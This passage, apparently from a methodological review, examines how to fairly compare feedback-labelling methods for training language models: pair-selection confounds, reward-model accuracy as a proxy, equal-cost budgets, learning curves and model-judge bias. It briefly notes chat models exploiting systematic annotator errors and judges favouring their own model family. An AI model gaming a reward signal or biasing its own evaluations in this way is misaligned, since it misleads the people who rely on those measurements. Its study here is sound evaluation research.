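He and colleagues report no repeated training runs or random seeds. The two later experiments partly make up for this, because a chance result from one training run is unlikely to recur with another annotator or other prompts. Scoring one response at a time came first and the checklist came last in all three columns. The order of the four versions in between looks like noise. For example, asking for explanations alone came second in the first two columns and fifth in the third.

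It is less clear that better labels produced the winner's lead, because new instructions could also change which of a prompt's four responses were paired. Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 8, 7, 7 and 5 under one set of instructions. If tied responses are not paired, B and C do not form a pair. Under another set, the scores might be 8, 8, 6 and 5, so B and C would form a pair but A and B would not. No two responses switch order between the two sets of scores, but the resulting training data differs.

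The choice of pairs had large effects elsewhere in the same study. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 produced a model 9.35 points better on average than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. Pairs with a score gap of two or three beat pairs with a gap of one by 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of four or more by 5.42 points. By comparison, the best and worst of the six sets of instructions differed by only 3.12 points. He and colleagues also found that the six versions mostly agreed about which responses were better, which suggests that pair selection explains more of the difference between them.

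Another result from He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Taking a single score from the annotator model gave a better chat model than averaging five scores, by 1.9 points, even though averaging should normally make labels more accurate. They suggest that the single score avoids the noise of random sampling. But averaging also breaks ties, because it produces fractional scores. Two responses that would both have received a 7 may now get 7.2 and 7.0 and become a pair with hardly any difference in quality. If so, averaging could have improved the labels but produced worse pairs.

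To measure the effect of the labels alone, the researchers would have had to form the pairs once, before any scoring, and use each set of instructions only to decide which response won. They would also have needed a rule for ties. Dropping a pair from every arm if it is a tie under any version of the instructions keeps the pairs identical across arms, but leaves out some of the hardest comparisons. Forcing a choice keeps them but adds some random labels.

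### More help for annotators

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested the effect of giving human annotators more help. In the first arm, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge that particular pair. In the third, they followed a full protocol that included search engines and language models for checking facts and code. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding the data from the three arms raised it to 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2, respectively.

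The same people labelled the data in all three arms, which removes differences between annotators. But someone who sees a pair twice may remember the earlier answer, so the team gave each arm its own subset of the data, with a similar mix of tasks. As a result, the responses differed between arms. To check how much this mattered, the team trained a reward model on each subset before the experiment began. The scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

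That check shows how far apart two arms can be even when their annotation is the same. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided annotators is smaller than that 0.6-point difference, so it could be due to their subset of the data. The advantage of the notes over no help is 0.7 points, only slightly larger. If the subsets favoured one arm or the other by the full 0.6, the real advantage of the notes could be anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The full protocol beat unaided annotation by 2.8 points and beat the notes by 2.1, and the subsets are unlikely to explain differences that large.

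Even 0.6 is not a firm upper limit, since it appears to come from only one reward model per subset. The subsets might also differ in how much the extra help matters. For example, a search engine is much more useful for judging two answers about tax law than for judging two poems. The paper also doesn't report repeating any of the three arms.

Rotating the subsets among three groups of annotators would have solved most of this. The first group could label subset A without help, B with notes and C with the full protocol. The second would label A with notes, B with the full protocol and C without help, and the third would label A with the full protocol, B without help and C with notes. Each method would cover all three subsets, and no annotator would see the same pair twice.

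### Whether reward-model scores can stand in for the trained model

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotation test and most of *HelpSteer2-Preference* measure reward models, not chat models. A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better chat model, so the value of these results depends on how closely reward model accuracy usually correlates with chat model quality.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with an experiment in which only the labels varied. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect imitations. For every combination, they measured how accurately the imitation reproduced the standard's rankings, and how good a chat model it produced. Their measure of the chat model was

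$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average score under the true standard, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model optimized with the imitation and $\pi^*$ is the model optimized with the standard itself. If the starting model scores 2, the model optimized with the standard scores 6 and the one optimized with the imitation scores 5, the result is 0.75, meaning that the imitation delivered three-quarters of the possible improvement.

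The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several finished responses, and 0.61 with PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different chat models. The PPO runs had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which probably made them less predictable than ordinary training. But random reversals are a simple kind of error. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and a chat model can learn to exploit those.

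*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead of a simulated standard. Nine public reward models each scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, and the rejected one came from a random rank that was the same for every reward model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each reward model's pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models through Chatbot Arena.

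The best of the nine had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap equivalent to a win rate of about 56%. Llama had a rating of 1178 before the extra training, and four of the nine models ended up slightly below that. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chat models. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor of how good the chat model would be, with a correlation of 0.77.

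Both correlations are uncertain. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a test that can tell good models from bad ones may not be able to rank the good ones. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It also comes from the best of many measures they tried, so it would probably be lower in a new experiment.

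*RewardBench 2* shows a similar limit with a newer test. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses the reward models picked from a set of 16. The researchers also used 17 reward models for PPO. The lowest scores predicted weaker chat models, but all scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, provided that the reward model and the chat model came from the same family. When they came from different families, performance dropped sharply, even for reward models with top scores. A well-matched comparison of labels should avoid that drop, because every arm builds its reward model from the same starting point. Because of the plateau, though, two labelling methods might differ by ten points in accuracy and still produce equally good chat models.

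He et al. found a case in which the scoring model with the lower RewardBench score led to the better chat model. They compared two models for scoring DPO responses: a specialized reward model with 94.3 on RewardBench, the top score at the time, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 84.0. The chat model trained using Llama's scores was 1.4 points better on average and ahead on every benchmark. Pair selection may again be part of the reason, because Llama gave whole numbers from 0 to 9, with many ties, while a specialized reward model gives continuous scores that almost never tie.

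Research since then has mostly confirmed the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to higher Arena-Hard scores, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. *R-Align* (2026) used the same setup to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of two reward models, which had similar benchmark accuracy and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on separate tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

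There is some evidence that better benchmarks can help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a much closer relationship with the results of PPO than earlier benchmarks had. Using several benchmarks may also be safer than relying on one. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with four of their own reward models, old and new:

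| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Trained chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
| Older, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
| New, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| New, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The seven-benchmark average ranked the chat models correctly, while RewardBench alone ranked the 27-billion-parameter reward model too high. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and most of these models differ in average score by much more than the labelling methods do. Still, these cases make it more likely that the full annotation protocol's 2.8-point advantage, also an average over several benchmarks, would carry over to a chat model. A 0.3-point difference on RewardBench, like the one between ratings and choices, is almost no evidence of which labels would train the better chat model.

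So reward-model accuracy is useful for screening. A developer with ten ideas for new annotation instructions can train ten reward models, discard the ideas that clearly lower accuracy on several tests, and train chat models for the rest. But accuracy is a poor basis for a final claim that a labelling method improves the trained model. Most new methods produce reward models that are already good, and the evidence that higher accuracy leads to a better trained model is weakest among those.

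### Methods that work by changing the responses

The main objection to matching is that some feedback methods exist to change the responses. In the text-span study, for example, the purpose of the feedback was to produce rewritten responses. A matched comparison would discard them and keep only a vote, which could make a method that works well in practice appear useless. The problem is even clearer for methods that choose which pairs to label. Their label-only effect is zero by design, because all their benefit comes from the choice of pairs, which a matched comparison would hold fixed.

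This is a good objection to using the label-only effect as the sole measure of a method. But it doesn't justify comparing only the complete methods, because a developer can run additional arms and measure both effects. Let $Y(\text{responses}, \text{labels})$ be the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent, with responses and labels each coming from the old method or the new one. The whole-method effect then splits into two parts:

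$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{new labels}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{new responses}}$$

Suppose the old method gives a win rate of 50%, new labels on old responses give 52%, old labels on new responses give 58%, and the complete new method gives 63%. The complete method adds 13 points. Changing the labels first attributes 2 of those points to the labels and 11 to the responses, while changing the responses first attributes 5 to the labels and 8 to the responses. Both splits are valid, because the new labels raise the win rate more when applied to the new responses. This could happen if annotators had fact-checking tools and the new responses contained more factual claims. The effect of changing only the labels therefore depends on which responses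 are labeled, and researchers who report it should say where those responses came from.

The final experiment by He and colleagues shows why this matters. They started with 14,000 ordinary pairs and made one improvement at a time. Better scoring instructions added 1.78 points, better selection of pairs another 2.46, and better selection of prompts another 1.07. These gains total 5.31 points, but the experiment tested the improvements only in that order. No arm combined the better pairs with the old instructions, so the results do not show whether the better instructions would still have helped once the pairs were better.

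For many methods, a developer can afford all four arms, because they need only two sets of responses, each labelled in two ways. For a method based on rewriting, old labels on new responses would mean asking ordinary annotators to choose between each original and its rewrite. New labels on old responses could mean preferring whichever response has fewer marked faults. If there is money for only three arms, old labels on new responses is usually the best arm to add to the two complete methods. If that arm does as well as the new method, the developer can use the new responses and keep collecting simple votes.

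## The case for comparing at equal cost

A developer choosing between two feedback methods usually has a fixed amount to spend. If one method costs half as much per pair, the same money yields twice as many pairs, and a comparison that fixes the number of pairs ignores that advantage. On the equal-cost view, researchers should spend the same amount on each method, train on all the data they get and compare the resulting models. The comparison then includes the cheaper method's extra data, because anyone who adopts that method will have the extra data too.

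*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied the related question of how to divide a fixed data budget between preference pairs and example answers for a model to imitate. When data was scarce, spending the whole budget on example answers worked best. The best way to spend $500 may therefore differ from the best way to spend $50,000, so a comparison made at a single budget may not hold at others.

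### Pairs, hours and dollars

Suppose a developer can buy either careful judgements or quick votes. Crowdworkers paid $10 an hour make the careful judgements, using search tools and taking 12 minutes per pair, so each judgement costs $2. Specialists paid $80 an hour cast the quick votes, taking 3 minutes per pair, so each vote costs $4. Suppose also that 1,000 careful judgements produce a model with a 58% win rate, 1,000 quick votes produce one with 56%, and doubling either dataset adds 3 points.

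| What is equal | Careful judgements | Quick votes | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs, 58% | 1,000 pairs, 56% | Careful |
| 100 annotator hours | 500 pairs, 55% | 2,000 pairs, 59% | Quick |
| $4,000 | 2,000 pairs, 61% | 1,000 pairs, 56% | Careful |

The right row depends on what the developer is short of. Hours matter most when only a few people can do the work, and dollars when the developer can always hire more. Wages vary a lot between projects. *Safe RLHF* (2023) estimates its crowdworkers' average wage at $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, while Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid $20 an hour on the freelancing site Upwork.

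The dollar figure depends on which costs the researchers include. A fuller account of the cost of $n$ pairs is

$$C(n) = F + n\,(tw + g)$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of guidelines, software and engineering, $t$ is the annotator's time per pair, $w$ is the wage and $g$ is the cost of running models to generate, label or rewrite responses. Fixed costs can be large. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers alone cost them at least $60,000, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A method with $20,000 of fixed costs and a price of 1 cent per pair is more expensive than one with no fixed costs and a price of $1.30 until the dataset reaches about 15,500 pairs.

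Training costs money too, and some methods save on labels by using more compute. *AERO* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which comparisons to label, compares methods by win rate at the same number of labels and reports training compute separately. Reporting labels and compute separately seems better than giving a single total cost, because readers can apply their own prices.

### Human and synthetic data for the same money

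In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind. They took three base models (models that have only been pretrained), Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained them on two tasks: giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts.

The human data came from public datasets. For helpfulness, the strongest was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot responses under explicit guidelines. For summarization, it was OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR dataset. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 generated the conversations and posts, with two candidate responses for each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two candidates 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label.

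At commercial prices, a synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization, nearly all of it for judging. The full set of 105,128 helpfulness pairs cost $1,068, of which $16 was for generation. The researchers assumed that human data cost $1.30 per pair.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
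| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

They also tested $200 and $300. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses and then trained it on the pairs with DPO, using the same settings throughout. They ran every combination twice, with a different sample of data each time. A judge model compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with responses that people had preferred. A win rate of 50% means the judge rated the model's answers about as good as those responses.

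On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo got worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. The share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. HelpSteer3 barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

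On summarization, synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first $100. Human data helped Olmo and Llama little up to $1,000 and a lot at $13,000, but never as much as synthetic data did. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

The helpfulness runs also show that matching dollars or matching the number of pairs can lead to different conclusions about which data is better. At equal budgets, synthetic data always did at least as well as human data. But $100 of synthetic data is about 9,800 pairs, nearly the same number as in the $13,000 human arm, and at that size human data did better for both Llama and Qwen.

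Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. On summarization, moving 1% of the money to synthetic data replaces 100 human pairs with about 6,700 synthetic ones. Yet every split gave Llama a lower win rate (52% to 56%) than human data alone. So a method should get credit for extra data only if that data improves the model.

### Why one data size can mislead

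For Qwen on summarization, the researchers added more sizes of human dataset. These are some of the results:

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who tried only 230 pairs would conclude that the human data was harmful, because it halved the win rate. With 6,000 pairs the data would look useless, and with 10,000 it would look like a clear success. A learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of data, shows that these results are stages of the same process. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages Qwen's existing ability to summarize, and that more data is needed to improve on it. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarize before training, so they had little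 ability to lose.

Training length may be part of the explanation. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so each stage had about 29 training steps with 230 pairs and 1,250 with 10,000 pairs. Data and training length therefore grew together, and the curve can't show whether 230 pairs would have done better with a different learning rate or more passes.

Learning curves also need points close to where they cross. On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that human data needs roughly 100 times the budget of synthetic data, but they tested no human dataset between 769 and 10,000 pairs, the range in which human data overtook synthetic data for Llama and Qwen. If 3,000 pairs were enough, they would cost $3,900, about ten times as much as $400 of synthetic data.

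### How much depends on the price and the datasets

The $1.30 is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues took the $60,000 that Ganguli's team spent on crowdworkers and divided it by the number of conversations, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 depending on which count they used. But those crowdworkers had a different job, which was to talk with a model and try to make it say something harmful. None of the human datasets the models trained on came from that project.

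The conclusion about small budgets doesn't depend much on this number, though. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. Only a much larger error would change it. For 10,000 human pairs to cost $400, each would have to cost 4 cents, which at $7 an hour pays for about 20 seconds of work. If 3,000 pairs were enough, each would have to cost 13 cents, which pays for just over a minute. The annotators in the text-span study took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers.

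The differences between the datasets are a bigger problem. The human and synthetic arms had different prompts, responses and labels, so the study compares whole datasets rather than labels alone. In summarization, the responses could explain much of the gap. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines how good a DPO-trained model becomes. The human pairs contain summaries from a 2020 dataset, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. A model that perfectly imitated the preferred summaries in the human dataset would win about half its comparisons, because the test references come from the same dataset. Qwen won 52% and Llama 59%, which is not far above half.

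Another arm, with Qwen-3-32B relabelling the 10,000 human summarization pairs, would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the responses. It would have cost about $200 at the paper's prices. If the new labels worked as well as the human ones, the remaining advantage of the synthetic set would have to come from its prompts and responses.

The helpfulness test may also have favoured the synthetic data. The test prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and the researchers had used a conversation from that dataset to show the generator the right format and length. HelpSteer3 was not designed to match the test in this way.

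Results also differed greatly between human datasets. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), one Reddit comment counts as better than another if it got a higher score despite being posted later. Training on SHP left all three models below their untrained baselines. Restricting it to four question-and-answer forums, keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores and taking one pair per post did not solve the problem. Reddit comments get votes for being funny or visible early as well as for being helpful, and they don't read like a chatbot's answers. Banerjee and colleagues place Anthropic's human data between SHP and HelpSteer3, but elsewhere they write that they used it only for testing and as a template, so this result is unclear.

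For a developer with up to $1,000 and a base model of about this size, the synthetic package was the better buy on both tasks, and no plausible price for human labels would change that. HelpSteer3 can overtake it on helpfulness for two of the three models, at a budget somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000. The synthetic package's limit may be specific to this pipeline, since one small model generated all the responses. The study doesn't show whether people or models provide better training labels, because the two never labelled the same training pairs.

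### Separating volume from label quality

An equal-cost comparison is more useful if it also shows how much of the gain came from having more data. Let $W_A(n)$ be the win rate after training on $n$ pairs from method $A$, and $W_B(n)$ the same for method $B$. If the budget buys $n_A$ pairs from one and $n_B$ from the other, then

$$W_A(n_A) - W_B(n_B) = \underbrace{W_A(n_B) - W_B(n_B)}_{\text{same amount of data}} + \underbrace{W_A(n_A) - W_A(n_B)}_{\text{extra data}}$$

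In the example of careful judgements and quick votes, careful judgements led by 5 points when each method had a budget of $4,000. With 1,000 pairs each, the lead was 2 points, so the other 3 came from the second 1,000 careful judgements. The 2-point lead, which is the "same amount" term, still includes the effect of any difference in prompts and responses.

Measuring the split requires one more arm, in which the researchers cut the larger dataset to the size of the smaller one, as CH-Wang and colleagues did when they reduced 1,303 pairs to 277. It is best to cut at random, repeat the cut with several draws, and decide in advance whether to remove individual pairs or whole prompts. If each prompt yields five pairs, a random fifth of the pairs still covers most of the prompts, while keeping every pair from a fifth of the prompts gives much less variety. Cutting whole prompts matches annotators'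 effort better, because it also removes the work that went into those prompts.

Two datasets with the same number of pairs can contain very different amounts of text. HelpSteer3 examples average 1,052 tokens across the full dataset, and the synthetic helpfulness examples average about 180. Ten thousand examples would contain roughly 10.5 million tokens in HelpSteer3 and 1.8 million in the synthetic dataset. A researcher who suspects this difference matters can cut the longer dataset to the same number of tokens and see whether the ranking changes.

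Training steps are harder to match. If every arm makes two passes through its data, the arm with the smaller dataset trains for fewer steps. If every arm trains for the same number of steps, the model sees each example in the smaller dataset more often and may start to memorize it. Neither rule is fair in every case. The simplest solution is to run both comparisons, or to tune the number of steps for each arm on validation data, trying the same number of values for each.

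Adding more data may not improve the model. In an experiment with reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set and did not beat the model trained on the starting set alone. With curated data, performance kept improving as more was added. The two sources could look equally good at small sizes, so a single comparison there would miss that only the curated data was worth scaling up.

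Whole curves also show developers how many labels they would save. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four training procedures with up to 200,000 labels, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their best procedure, which collects labels on pairs where its reward model is most uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard offline training on 200,000. However, a reward model simulated all the human choices and also judged the results.

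They also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold gain. This projection comes from fitting the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each procedure's win rates, where $a$ is the number of labels at which the model draws level with its starting point and $b$ sets how fast it improves after that. A billion labels is 5,000 times more than the offline procedure ever received. The tenfold saving is a measurement, at least for simulated feedback, but the thousandfold one depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

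### When the model improves during collection

Developers often collect feedback in rounds and retrain the model between them. The data then grows and improves at the same time, because annotators in later rounds see responses from a better model.

In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) at Autodesk, a design-software company, trained small language models to produce floor plans for apartment buildings. For each building outline, an architect rated and ranked four generated plans, then corrected the best one. Ten architects produced about 10,400 corrected plans and 90,600 preference pairs.

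To see how performance changed with the amount of feedback, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues retrained a model on the first 1,500 examples, then the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. They trained three times at each size and checked whether the resulting plans met geometric and functional rules. Performance generally improved with more examples, with the largest gains at 3,000 and 9,000. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the effect of more data, because the examples in the larger sets came partly from later and better models.

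That makes the curve hard to use for deciding when to stop. The researchers conclude that returns diminish as the dataset grows, but one of the two largest gains came at the final size. The last examples may have been especially good because a better model had generated the plans, or the model may have needed that much data. Later examples may also have cost less, since better plans should have taken less time to correct. The architects' rating scale described a good plan as fixable in about a minute and a poor one as needing four or five.

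The researchers could help separate these explanations by training three more models on the same data, one on the first 3,000 examples, one on the last 3,000 and one on 3,000 drawn at random from every round. If the last 3,000 worked best, the likely reason would be that the collecting model had improved, although the architects might also have become better at the task.

Another approach is to keep the number of labels fixed and vary the model that generates the responses, as Asghari and colleagues did. Their offline procedure drew every response from the starting model. Their periodic procedure retrained the model after every 25,600 labels and used it to generate the next batch of responses, with otherwise much the same training. Updating the model this way led to higher win rates from the same number of labels.

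A feedback method's small early advantage can grow into a large one over several rounds. If one method produces a slightly better model in the first round, that model generates better responses for the second round. An equal-cost comparison should let this happen, because a developer who adopts the method will get the same benefit. Researchers can also run a version in which both methods label the same responses in every round, to measure how much the feedback itself contributed.

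## Whether the judge favours one of the methods

All of these comparisons end with a win rate, which depends on a judge who makes mistakes. Mistakes that affect every arm equally only make a real difference harder to detect, but mistakes that favour one arm can produce an apparent gain where none exists. Adding test prompts doesn't correct this bias and only makes the wrong result look more precise.

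### When judge errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose for now that the verdict people would give is the correct one. Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the trained model to its opponent. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is how often it picks the trained model when people would. Its specificity, $q_0$, is how often it picks the opponent when people would. The trained model's recorded wins are then a mixture of deserved wins that the judge recognises and undeserved ones that it grants by mistake:

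$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, a true win rate of 50% appears as $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 55%.

Whether those five extra points matter depends on the opponent. Suppose the old and new arms both play against the same reference model, and the judge has the same error rates for both. Subtracting one observed win rate from the other gives

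$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor in front is called Youden's index, or $J$, and here it is 0.5. True win rates of 50% and 60% appear as 55% and 60%, so the gap is halved. The better arm still leads, and two equally good arms would still tie. But if the judge's specificity is 0.7 for the new arm and 0.8 for the old one, and both arms truly win 50% of the time, the new arm scores 55% and the old one 50%.

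When the two arms are compared directly with each other, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 favours one arm, because it recognises that arm's wins more often than the other's. If each arm is truly better in half the comparisons, the measured split is 55 to 45. The judge's errors leave an even split unchanged only if sensitivity and specificity are equal.

A judge may favour one of two feedback methods even though both arms usually start from the same base model, because the arms then learn from different data and one may move closer to the kind of answer the judge favours. Researchers sometimes argue that a judge's bias must cancel, and this is reasonable for one bias in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). There, GPT-5.1 judged answers from different configurations of a pipeline in which it had written every answer, so a bias towards its own writing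 should favour neither side.

### When the test asks the same question as the training

A judge can favour one method when the test collects judgements in the same format as that method's training data. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings from 1 to 7 with choices between two responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of feedback, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each. Alpaca-7B, which was not retrained, wrote 64 responses to each of 553 test instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each instruction.

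People then compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They either chose the better answer or rated each answer separately, in which case the higher rating counted as a win. The table shows how many points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on choices | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | +11.2 | +5.3 |
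| Ratings | +4.3 | +5.0 |

The arm trained on choices had more data, 46,500 choices against 24,600 ratings, which could explain some of its lead in the top row. The extra data can't explain why the lead disappeared when people switched to ratings, because the reward models had not changed. Ratings also produce more ties, which makes them a less sensitive test, but that should have shrunk both gains, and only one shrank. With 553 instructions, chance could easily produce the slight reversal in the bottom row. The lost lead is better evidence that the format matters, though it comes from a single experiment with weak models.

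Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and human choices for the same 500 pairs of responses, and the two matched only 41% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other did not. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of cases. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, because different people gave the ratings and the choices.

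People may weigh qualities differently in the two formats, but the paper is unclear about how. Its abstract says people rate denser responses higher, but in its main example people rated a dense response low and then chose it over the alternative.

In CH-Wang and colleagues' study of marked passages, the human test used comparisons between answers, as did the A/B arm's training data. Any advantage from this shared format would have helped the A/B arm, which still lost, so the result for marked passages is slightly more convincing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the chat model trained on choices led on AlpacaEval, which also compares answers in pairs, so the shared format could account for some of its lead. A developer can check for this effect by testing both arms in both formats.

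### When the judge is related to the training data

A model judge may also prefer an arm because a related model produced that arm's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained one copy of Mistral-7B to imitate each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. The three teacher models then judged these students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

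Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that teacher $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, and $A_j$ is the average of $W(j,j)$ and $W(j,i)$. The score measures how far each student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average from both teachers. If two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, the averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

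| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins. The students in each comparison had the same base model and training prompts, so sharing these does not make a judge's errors equal for both students.

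GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, meaning that they gave similar verdicts on each other's students. This could be because neither judge was biased or because both favour similar responses. When two judges disagree, the score can't show which is wrong, because it doesn't use human verdicts.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took comparisons that people had already judged, in which one response came from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4's rate of wrongly picking its student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly picking the rival, which means its sensitivity exceeded its specificity by the same amount. That gap is enough to give the student a win rate of about 59% in an even match. GPT-4 may partly have been favouring long or neatly formatted answers rather than its own students, but the effect on the comparison would be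 the same.

Leakage was much weaker in another experiment, where the teachers chose between two responses instead of writing answers. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on those choices with DPO, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A score of 5.2% would turn an even match into about 53 to 47, a shift still as large as some of the gains that developers report for new feedback methods. The risk is therefore greatest for methods in which a model writes or rewrites the responses.

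Switching to a different model from the same company may not be enough to stop the judge favouring one of the methods. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was still 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. But a small classifier could tell the answers of three students apart 82% of the time, so the students had picked up some traits from their teachers. Style seems to be one of these traits, because the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

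Some more recent judges still favour answers from their own model family. In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave GPT models win rates of 76% to 83% against strong models from other companies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to GPT-5.1's more than 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, however, leaned against Claude models. Win rates like these can't fully separate bias from real quality.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, could compare the judges' verdicts with human ones. They paired judges with response-writing models from the same family, and in nine of the twelve pairings the judge favoured its own family.

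A developer can avoid most of this bias by choosing a judge from a model family that wasn't used to produce either arm's data, then repeating the test with a judge from another family. If the two judges disagree about which arm is better, only human verdicts can settle the question.

### Order, length and formatting

Many model judges favour whichever response is shown first. The usual remedy is position swapping, in which the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. A response wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

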